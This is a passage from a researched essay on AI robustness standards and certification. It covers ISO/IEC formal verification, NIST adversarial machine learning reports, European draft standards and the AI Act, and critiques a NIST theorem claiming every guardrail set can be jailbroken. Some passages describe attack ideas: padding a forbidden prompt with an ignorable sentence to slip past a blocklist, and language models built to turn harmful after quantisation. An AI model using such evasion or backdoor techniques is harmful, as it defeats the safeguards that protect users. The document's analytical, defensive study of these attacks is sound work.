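- *Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. A robustness guarantee is a stability property.
- *Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. The developer measures the variation, finds out which inputs cause it, and compares the result with what people already know about the task.
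- *Relevance* ranks the inputs by how much they affect the output. A developer could use it to find out whether a classifier relies on the background of a picture.
- *Reachability* concerns an AI agent in a given environment, and whether the agent can reach a certain set of states, such as a collision.

The definitions contain some slips, which are awkward in a standard about stating things exactly, though most engineers will see what ISO/IEC meant. A note in the published text describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when a change to the input is informative, which is the opposite of what the term means. The 2022 draft had this right. The published text also defines "model checking", a technique for searching through all the states a system can reach, as a "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of "model".

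### A criterion without a pass mark

ISO/IEC give the most detail on stability. A developer can ask a closed question, such as whether the variation stays below a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the stable region is. The developer then writes a stability criterion, which must define at least the inputs it covers, the possible outputs and the expected property. The criterion has to hold throughout the domain, so checking it on a set of examples isn't enough. The criterion also depends on knowing the right answer in advance. ISO/IEC recommend a stability criterion for any neural network that makes decisions, such as a classifier.

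Suppose a developer applied this to the CNN-7 network that Ladner and colleagues verified on CIFAR-10. For each test picture, the inputs would be all pictures within 2/255 of it, the outputs would be the ten labels, and the property would be that the label stays correct. The developer could equally choose 8/255 or 1/255. The standard gives a methodology but doesn't specify which limit to use or what share of pictures must pass.

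The rules for comparing networks are stricter. Two results are comparable only if the networks perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and has the same objective. A maker couldn't use the criterion to claim that a network with 66% at 2/255 is more robust than a competitor's with 35% at 8/255. This helps protect buyers, because published robustness figures often differ in this way.

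For the proof, the developer can choose among solvers, abstract interpretation, model checking and two kinds of reachability analysis, one for deterministic environments and one for environments that involve chance or unknown events. The standard covers several types of network, including transformers. ISO/IEC write that formal methods can have trouble with scale but are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". This is true only in the weak sense that a developer can state a property of GPT-2 and run a verifier on it. No sound verifier can yet handle the full model. The standard allows three results, and the likely one for large networks is "inconclusive".

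Formal methods also have a role at every later stage of the network's life. The developer uses them during development to identify which features the network recognises, and during verification and validation to cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of perturbations. The developer does further checks at deployment, then monitors whether the network's robustness has changed once it is in use. After any retraining, the developer has to run the verifier again, because a proof applies to one set of weights.

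The 2023 text is the first edition. ISO/IEC prepared it with the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, but the European version has lagged. In January 2023, a catalogue entry still listed the European adoption of ISO/IEC's text at a preliminary stage.

### NIST on three defences and what they cost

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025) classifies attacks and defences but doesn't prescribe a procedure. After reviewing the long record of broken defences, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes that have held up. They caution that adversarial training reduces accuracy and takes more computation, and that smoothing usually gives a guarantee for only some test inputs. They see "significant potential" in formal verification, but warn that it scales poorly, takes a lot of computation and supports only some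 of the mathematical operations that networks use.

The verifiers they name, such as Reluplex and DeepPoly, predate α,β-CROWN, so their account omits much of the recent progress. Their conclusion still holds for large models.

Vassilev and colleagues also explain that engineers have long used formal methods in avionics and cryptography, mainly where regulations require it, but that the very high cost has kept most other industries from adopting them. Their use on neural networks depends above all on whether verifiers can handle the models people want to use at a price they will pay. Research would also have to keep up with rapid changes in AI code. A company that updates its model every month would need new proofs each time.

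### Trade-offs and missing benchmarks

Robustness also conflicts with aims other than accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a system optimised for accuracy alone tends to be less robust and less fair, while one optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They also report conflicts between robustness and explainability, and between privacy and fairness. A standard that set only a demanding robustness target could therefore lead makers to build products that treat some groups of people worse.

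Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing systems by Pareto optimality. One system is a Pareto improvement on another if it does better on at least one aim and no worse on the others. For example, the CIFAR-10 network LipNeXt has higher standard accuracy than CNN-7, but CNN-7 has higher certified accuracy at nearly the same pixel limit, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. A third network with 80% standard and 50% certified accuracy would be a worse choice than either, because both score higher on both measures. The choice between LipNeXt and CNN-7 is of a kind that usually can't be settled mathematically. Vassilev and colleagues leave it to the organisation, and they deliberately make no recommendation about how much risk is acceptable.

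An assessor needs comparable figures to apply this method, and NIST's report describes these as scarce. Without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods. RobustBench and the verification competition have reduced this problem for image classifiers at a few fixed limits. But Vassilev and colleagues also want defences tested against unforeseen attacks, which a fixed benchmark can't do. They advise the inventors of a defence to try to break it themselves and to measure all the competing aims at once, although they admit this makes evaluation more expensive.

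Two of their other warnings affect what a proof would cover. The first concerns quantised models, whose weights are stored with fewer digits so that the model can run on a phone or other small device. The rounding can make the model less robust, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantises it. A proof about the full-precision model would not apply to the quantised one, so an assessor would have to verify the version that customers install.

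The second warning concerns models that take several kinds of input, such as pictures and text. An attack on one kind can succeed even when the others are unchanged, and researchers have built attacks that change several kinds at once. A defence that considers changes to only one kind of input is therefore unlikely to be robust.

NIST's report also contains evidence that real attackers don't behave like those in most proofs. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal perturbation. A guarantee for small changes to each pixel would not cover a cropped image. ISO/IEC's example of the rotated car is closer to these attacks, and a developer could write a similar property for cropping.

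### The 2026 successor turns to agents

On 9 November 2026, NIST published Special Publication 2400-102, a draft successor with the same title and most of the same authors as the 2025 report. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them. The 2025 edition indexed attacks on predictive and generative AI separately and covered agent security in one short section. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents.

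The announcement describes the draft as a report on "Super Intelligence", and the abstract by Vassilev and colleagues uses "SI systems" where the 2025 abstract had "AI systems". Otherwise the two abstracts are almost the same. The draft is still a taxonomy with a glossary, meant to inform later standards and practice guides, so a developer can't pass or fail it. The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, and the final text may differ.

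The shift to agents makes sense, because a deceived agent can do more damage than a deceived classifier. It also moves NIST's attention away from the systems that verifiers handle best. The proofs available for agents, such as Dongol's, concern the software around the model, and a taxonomy of attacks could help with such proofs by listing the routes that the software has to block. NIST has separately published a theorem that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

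### The European drafts

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to join the work, lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in that request. A maker who follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so the wording of these standards matters more than that of a NIST report.

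At first the committee covered accuracy and robustness together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists "Accuracy and robustness" as Part 2 of a planned standard, EN 18229, and gives May 2025 as the start of work. The scope was "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general requirements for every industry. The combined text finished its committee stage on 5 May 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute.

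The committee then split it up. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN still uses the old title but also describes the content as transparency. Accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5, and DIN dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026.

| European standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published |
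| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In preparation, no draft listed by DIN |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | In preparation, no draft listed by DIN |

The robustness part, which is the closest to adversarial examples, is therefore among the least advanced, and people outside the committee can't yet tell whether it will mention formal methods. According to StandICT.eu's summary, the accuracy part will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. If the robustness part follows the same plan, it is unlikely to set a perturbation limit, because no single limit would suit a camera, a spam filter and a medical scanner.

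The committee has published standards on other matters, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. An overview from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, counts 18 published standards and 35 under development. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes it as exceptional and temporary.

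### What the cybersecurity draft asks for

The draft that deals directly with adversarial examples is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, issued in May 2026. It covers AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and is meant to support the Act's article on cybersecurity. Its five groups of problems are adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, so in December 2026 the text is still a draft and may change.

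The draft takes a developer through a sequence of tasks:

1. Describe the system's circumstances, including where and how people will use it.
2. Identify its weaknesses, the threats that could exploit them, and the resulting risks.
3. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
4. Test the system and compare the results with acceptance criteria.
5. Document all of this.

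For adversarial testing, the developer has to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and address what the attacker is assumed to know. The draft also has a clause on which events in a system's life trigger testing. These headings match much of what Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues asked for: a stated threat model, attacks suited to the defence, and a new test when the defence changes. The protection they give will depend on the details, but the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for attack budgets or minimum scores for the many kinds of system covered.

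The draft doesn't require formal proof. Its headings on verification list only kinds of testing, such as adversarial testing, tests of resistance to poisoning, and red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker. The introduction gives four principles for interpreting the requirements. One is that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, so the measures aim for appropriate resilience and don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Another is that a developer may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with a different measure if the technical documentation justifies the choice.

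That second principle is sensible, since the same technique won't suit a language model and a small sensor network, but it makes the assessor's job difficult. A developer could argue that verification isn't attainable for a large image classifier and offer attack tests instead, and the assessor would have to judge whether those tests were good enough. The scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. For adversarial examples, a criterion would have to specify the perturbation set, the attack and the required score before two assessors could be expected to reach the same verdict.

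ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published separate baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as a technical specification in April 2025. They too call for security testing before release and don't require a formal proof.

### Proof as one kind of evidence

All these bodies allow proof as evidence about part of a system, but none of the documents requires it for the whole system. ISO/IEC describe formal methods as complementary to other ways of building trust in a network's robustness. A developer following the European cybersecurity draft could include a proof in the technical documentation, because the draft calls for mitigation based on evidence and doesn't exclude any kind of evidence.

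Checking ISO/IEC's reachability property comes closest to verifying a system, because it covers the agent's surroundings as well as the network. Bak and Tran's closed-loop study of aircraft collision avoidance is an example. The 2023 standard doesn't require this kind of analysis, but a developer could present one under it and would then have to supply the model of the environment and defend its assumptions.

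This caution is reasonable, because most products, including any that contain a large language model, could not meet a general requirement to prove the whole AI system robust. But it also slows the adoption of formal methods, if Vassilev and colleagues are right that industries adopt them mainly when regulations require them. As long as no AI standard requires a proof, few makers have a reason to pay for one or to train their networks so that proofs succeed. A standards body could begin with small networks whose inputs are physical quantities, such as those for collision avoidance. Verifiers are already fast enough to make it practical to require proof of a short list of written properties for these networks.

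## NIST's argument that no fixed set of guardrails suffices

Nobody has a short list of written properties to prove about a chatbot, and on 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that every finite set of guardrails (the rules, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from giving forbidden answers) lets some adversarial prompt through. If the proof established this, no assessor could verify that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, whatever the budget. NIST concluded that developers must keep monitoring and updating a system after securing it. That is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it.

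The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the first author of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* report. Vassilev set it out in a 2025 preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and the peer-reviewed magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. The day after NIST's announcement, Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported the conclusion as proved, and the Royal Australian Air Force repeats it in online learning material. Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the proof.

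### A policy, a forbidden set and a checker

An organisation that runs an AI system has a policy, Π, on which prompts the system must block. The set of all possible prompts, Ω, contains every finite string of characters, including meaningless ones. The policy forbids the prompts in a subset, Γ, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Vassilev calls a system aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the forbidden ones, and secure if attackers can't force it out of alignment.

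A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 if T is true and p is a proof that it can verify. Vassilev treats guardrails of every kind as checkers, from the cleaning of training data to filters on the model's answers. The main result, Theorem 2, is that for any checker there is a truth T related to the forbidden prompts such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

So there is a truth that the checker will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers. Vassilev infers that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will get past it and make the system release forbidden information.

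The theorem adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as long as a program could list the rules. Vassilev closely follows Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which uses the lengths of computer programs.

### The search program that contradicts itself

Vassilev first shows that the set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could make a longer one with the same harmful request by adding a sentence about the weather to the front and telling the model to ignore that sentence.

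The truth that escapes the checker is

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits,

where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a whole number. If x is the letter "a" repeated a million times, T is false for n = 1,000, because a program of about twenty characters can print x. A million characters chosen at random almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. Whatever n is, T holds for infinitely many forbidden prompts. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt.

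Now suppose the checker accepts a proof of T for at least one forbidden prompt. A program could find that prompt as follows:

1. Start with i = 1.
2. Go through every forbidden prompt x of up to i bits and, for each, every possible proof p of up to i bits.
3. If the checker accepts p as a proof of T for x, print x and stop.
4. Otherwise add 1 to i and return to step 2.

The number n appears only once in this program and takes about log₂ n bits to write down. Everything else, including the checker, has a fixed length. If n is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. Suppose it stops and prints x. Then a program of about 10,020 bits outputs x, although the checker has accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. The checker accepts only proofs of true statements, so the program must run for ever. The checker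 therefore accepts no proof of T for any forbidden prompt at this n, even though T is true for infinitely many of them.

The contradiction is a precise form of an old paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" describes that number in twelve words.

### From program length to jailbreaks

T concerns the shortest program that prints a prompt, whereas a guardrail must determine whether the policy forbids the prompt. When Vassilev introduces the checker, the example of a truth is that the policy deems a given prompt unacceptable, but the proof never uses that statement.

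Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb" and allows all others. The forbidden set is infinite, so the theorem applies, and for large n no checker can prove T for any forbidden prompt. Yet a filter that searches for the word catches every forbidden prompt and blocks nothing else. This would be a poor policy, because it allows a request for "an explosive device", but the theorem still holds for it, so the theorem can't imply that some forbidden prompt always gets through.

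Vassilev presents this generality as the main advance. According to the paper, earlier impossibility results rest on strong assumptions, for example about how adversarial prompts are distributed, whereas this one assumes only that AI systems compute. That assumption is very weak, but a result that holds for every policy, including those a simple filter can enforce, can't show which policies are impossible to enforce.

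Step 2 of the search program goes through the forbidden prompts, so the program must be able to identify them. If it can, it already contains a perfect filter for the policy, which Vassilev wants to show cannot exist. If it can't, nobody can run the program as written, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

This gap is easy to repair by searching all prompts instead. The same contradiction then shows that, for large n, the checker accepts no proof of T for any prompt, forbidden or not. Vassilev later uses this wider search to argue that there are truths no AI system can prove. So Theorem 2 is correct, but the repaired proof doesn't use the policy and applies equally to harmless requests.

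Real guardrails can also act without proof. A classifier can block a prompt because it scores as suspicious, and it will sometimes be wrong. In the extreme case, a filter that refuses every prompt is a finite guardrail that no attacker can get past. That filter is useless and fails Vassilev's definition of alignment, which requires the system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof doesn't use that requirement.

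To matter in practice, a theorem would have to show that any filter that accepts enough harmless prompts must also accept some harmful ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit of this kind. It shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

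In NIST's announcement, Vassilev extends the claim to any defensive infrastructure around an AI system. That is too broad, because no prompt can make an agent use a web tool that the monitor in Dongol's proof has withdrawn, if the proof's assumptions hold.

### The version for finite prompts

Real systems accept prompts only up to a maximum length, the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's Theorem 3 is meant to cover these systems. Its proof compares the forbidden prompts with the strings that programs of up to n bits can output, and considers two cases.

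In the first case, those programs output every forbidden prompt. T is then false for all of them, so the checker never accepts it, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't accept, and a checker that rejects a false one is working correctly.

In the second case, at least one forbidden prompt has no program of up to n bits, and Vassilev runs the same search as before. The argument again works only if n is larger than the length of the search program. But n can't grow freely here, because a program can print any prompt by containing its text, so T is false once n is slightly larger than the length of the longest prompt.

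At Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompt that fits in a window of a million tokens has about 32 million bits, or four megabytes. The proof's contradiction therefore arises only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than that. A classifier with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, 500 times that limit. Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes classifiers of this size, but the proof doesn't establish its conclusion for them.

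Theorem 3 also fails for a checker that stores every true statement of the form T in a table. With finitely many prompts, there are only finitely many such statements, so the checker can accept them all. Nobody could compile this table in practice, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any checker. A second table could list every forbidden prompt that fits in the context window. Vassilev is right that no organisation has the resources to go through all those prompts, but that is a resource limit, which can be established without Gödel's results.

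### What Rice's theorem rules out

An older theorem comes closer to the limit NIST describes. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no program can decide, for every program given to it, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

If a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain forbidden text, it could also tell whether any program ever finishes. For any program Q, we could build a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the text. The new program prints the text if and only if Q finishes, so checking it would show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program.

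This does limit some guardrails because of what their policies forbid. If a policy forbids prompts containing code that would delete a user's files when run, no filter can block all such code and allow all harmless code. A filter could keep the files safe by blocking everything it can't prove harmless, but it would also reject some useful programs.

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs with unlimited memory and running time. A typical trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so its robustness is decidable, meaning some program always reaches the right answer in finite time. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a limit of 8/255, that program could run the network on all 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. Complete verifiers usually need far fewer steps, although the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

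The same holds for a language model with fixed weights, a finite window and a maximum answer length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of a million tokens, there are about 10^4,700,000 full-length prompts. If someone had specified which answers are forbidden, a program could in principle check every prompt and every answer the model might give to it, but it would never finish in practice.

For an assessor today, an undecidable question may look the same as one that takes too much computation to answer. Researchers can reduce the computation by training networks whose properties are easier to prove, or by verifying a small component instead of the whole model, but no advance in computing would produce a method that decides an undecidable question in every case. Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, and engineers regularly prove properties of software that they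 wrote with proof in mind.

### The case for continuous updating

NIST recommends constant red teaming to find new adversarial prompts, updates to harden the guardrails against them, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The theorem gives no reason to expect the updates to help, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite and would fail too if every finite set failed.

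Vassilev accepts this and compares updating to adding new statements to a mathematical theory, after which the same difficulty returns. Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Vassilev also points out that the proof doesn't show how to construct an attack, which leaves defenders room to improve. The economic argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much each update raises the cost of an attack. The theorem doesn't address that, and Vassilev's paper gives no estimate.

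The first step of the proof also shows how an update can fail. If a developer adds a newly discovered prompt to a list of blocked texts, the attacker can put a sentence about the weather in front of it and try again. An update has to cover variants of the prompt, for example by retraining a classifier on many rewritten versions of the attack.

Experience supports updating guardrails. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences for images, and adaptive attacks have since broken defences for language models. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. Help Net Security adds that prompt injection became a recurring cause of incidents in working products during 2025, and that OWASP, a software-security organisation, ranked it first among the risks of language models. Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier was a useful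 update, since testers then found fewer serious attacks per query.

Other evidence in the same Help Net Security article is less relevant. The article reports a Stanford finding that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the guardrails of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these figures don't show what an attacker can do with prompts alone. The article also quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who wants a predefined set of attacks to run automatically after every change to a model, prompt or agent. This would catch old weaknesses that an update had reopened but, like any fixed set of tests, could miss new ones.

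How often a guardrail needs updating depends on how it works. A classifier trained on past attacks may miss new ones, so its owner has to keep looking for them and retraining it. An interpreter that keeps untrusted text out of an agent's plan doesn't need updating each time someone words an attack differently. Its owner still has to fix bugs, and has to recheck the assumptions behind its security proof whenever the agent gets a new tool or data source.

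## How a system gets a certificate, and what the certificate covers

Buyers of AI products usually can't recheck the assumptions behind a security proof or run a verifier on weights that the maker keeps secret, so they rely on a certificate. How much they can learn from it depends on what the assessor examined, which may be the maker's management, its engineers' working methods or the product itself.

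### From a requirement to a certificate

Take a bicycle helmet sold in the European Union. It reaches the shop through these steps:

1. *Requirement.* The law on protective equipment requires a helmet to absorb impacts.
2. *Standard.* The European standard EN 1078 turns this into a number. When the helmet hits a flat steel block at about 5.4 metres per second, the dummy head inside may decelerate at no more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity.
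3. *Evidence.* A laboratory drops sample helmets and records the deceleration.
4. *Assessor.* A notified body, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, checks the results and the maker's documents.
5. *Certificate.* The notified body issues a certificate for that model, valid for up to five years.
6. *Surveillance.* The maker must keep production the same, and authorities can buy helmets in shops and test them.

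An AI system can go through the same steps, but no standard yet sets a numerical requirement for robustness equivalent to the 250 g limit. European law requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without a standard to define that level. An assessor can check that the maker set a target and met it, but has no agreed basis for deciding whether the target was high enough.

### An organisation, a process or a product

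ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing an organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An accredited certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company could still sell a classifier that PGD defeats on every picture, as long as the company had assessed the risk and recorded its decision to accept it.

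The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001 to meet this requirement, because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently and have different aims. ISO/IEC's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on what the organisation wants to achieve, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

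Other certificates cover a development process. IEC 62443-4-1, for example, sets requirements for how makers of industrial control equipment analyse threats, test for weaknesses and handle reported flaws. A similar certificate for neural networks could require engineers to follow ISO/IEC's method for proving robustness properties. The certificate would show that they ran a verifier, even if the result was "inconclusive".

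Only a product certificate can show that a particular network has a particular property, but an update to the network can invalidate it. An organisation can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if it releases new weights every week. This makes the certificate practical for products that change often, but it gives no information about any particular product.

### Two precedents for verified products

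NIST has validated cryptographic modules since 1995, in a programme run jointly with the Canadian government. A module is the chip, device or software library that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests it against a standard called FIPS 140, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so makers have a strong reason to apply. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants agencies to buy AI in the same way. Every delivered system would come with evidence of which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs an AI company.

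The comparison with cryptographic modules is weakest on the specification, because nobody can list the correct answer to "contains a pedestrian" for every possible image. The encryption standard AES, by contrast, fixes exactly one correct output for every key and block of data. A laboratory can therefore check a module's outputs against known ones, and two laboratories that disagree can find out which made a mistake.

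Taylor also argues for publishing the tests, as cryptographers publish their algorithms. This works in cryptography because a good cipher stays secure even when the attacker knows the algorithm. Publishing a set of attacks on neural networks, however, gives makers a reason to tune their products to those attacks. Publishing a property to be proved carries less of this risk, because a network trained to meet the requirement has the property.

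The Common Criteria, an international scheme based on the standard ISO/IEC 15408, come closer to proof. The maker writes a document called the security target, which states what the product is supposed to protect and against which threats. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document. The scheme has seven assurance levels, and the highest, EAL7, is called "formally verified design and tested". At this level, the maker has to express the security policy and the design in a formal language and prove that the design is consistent with the policy. Evaluators still test and review the code or hardware itself.

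Few products have reached EAL7, and they tend to be simple. One example is the data diode, a device that lets data flow between two networks in only one direction. The level measures how thoroughly evaluators checked the claims, not how much the claims cover, so a product with modest claims can reach a high level. To find out what the claims cover, a buyer has to read the security target as well as the certificate.

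Both schemes depend on a frozen version of the product and a written specification that stays the same during the assessment. A FIPS 140 certificate lists the module's version number and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. Under the Common Criteria, a maker who changes a certified product has to analyse the effects. The scheme can extend the existing certificate to cover a small change, but a major change needs a new evaluation.

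Even with ordinary software, when a maker repairs a security flaw in a validated module, the repaired version is not validated until the programme accepts the change. In the meantime, a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. If a developer updated an AI model every month, its customers would face that choice all the time.

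### The route through the European AI Act

The AI Act's main product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already have their own safety laws, which are listed in Annex I.

Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the explanatory summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, adversarial examples belong to the cybersecurity part, along with poisoned data and breaches of confidentiality. The robustness part covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe how researchers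 use "robustness" for both kinds of problem. They also compare the Act's provisions with the technical literature and find shortcomings. The Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity explains why Europe's draft cybersecurity standard deals with adversarial examples, while the planned robustness standard may not.

The Act sets no perturbation limit or minimum score. It requires technical measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The instructions for use must state the level of robustness the maker tested the system for, so a figure such as 60% certified accuracy would belong there.

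Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* restates that this presumption holds only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standard for the Act.

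If the final cybersecurity standard requires tests and documents, as the draft does, a maker who supplies them will get the presumption of conformity without submitting any proofs. A maker who submits proofs instead of following the standard will have to persuade an assessor that they satisfy Article 15. Makers therefore have a legal incentive to produce whatever kind of evidence the standard describes.

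The European Commission's checklist for approving standards might slightly favour proof. Under its criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company. A proof of a stated property meets these criteria better than an adaptive attack, whose result depends on the attacker's skill. Commission staff reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and identified the level of detail of the technical requirements as one of the main problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes the committee's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and suggests that a European benchmarking institute add more substantive ones.

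### Who does the assessing

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas in Annex III assess their own systems through an internal procedure, without a notified body. They check their quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that they developed the system as the documents describe. In ISO/IEC's conformity assessment vocabulary, the result is a declaration, not a certificate.

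The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A maker who has fully applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has issued in their place, can choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. If neither is available, or the maker has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by a later legal act.

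Products in Annex I follow the procedures of their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that the maker of a product with a high-risk AI component can still rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body if the product's own law allows it. Existing notified bodies may assess the AI in such products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties for those products begin, so to continue, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act. Each designation will list the types of system and the underlying technologies that the body is competent to assess.

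A notified body would need the model's weights to recheck a proof. The Act grants access to a trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. The maker can provide them voluntarily, but a notified body that can't rerun the verifier has to trust the maker's copy of the result. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III uses and five for Annex I products.

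None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reasons are delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the maker did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the European Parliament and Council, a grace period for systems already on the market before the new dates lets a maker keep selling units of the same model without new certification as long as the design stays the same, while a significant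 change to the design brings in all the duties. A company with an old, easily fooled model could therefore avoid an assessment by leaving it alone, but might need one if it redesigned the model to resist attacks.

### Who writes the yardstick

The presumption of conformity gives a lot of influence to JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates the work, that it happens in private, and that companies present political choices as technical ones. The group identified 143 participants. According to its questions to the European Commission (2025), more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9% from civil society.

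In contrast, the Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Participants who use information from the meetings may not reveal each other's affiliations without consent, and the Commission told the Observatory that it held no documents indicating them.

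The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. But the Ombudsman also suggested ways to increase transparency, and the announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public on 27 November. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to use its influence over private organisations, but the request does not oblige those organisations to publish anything.

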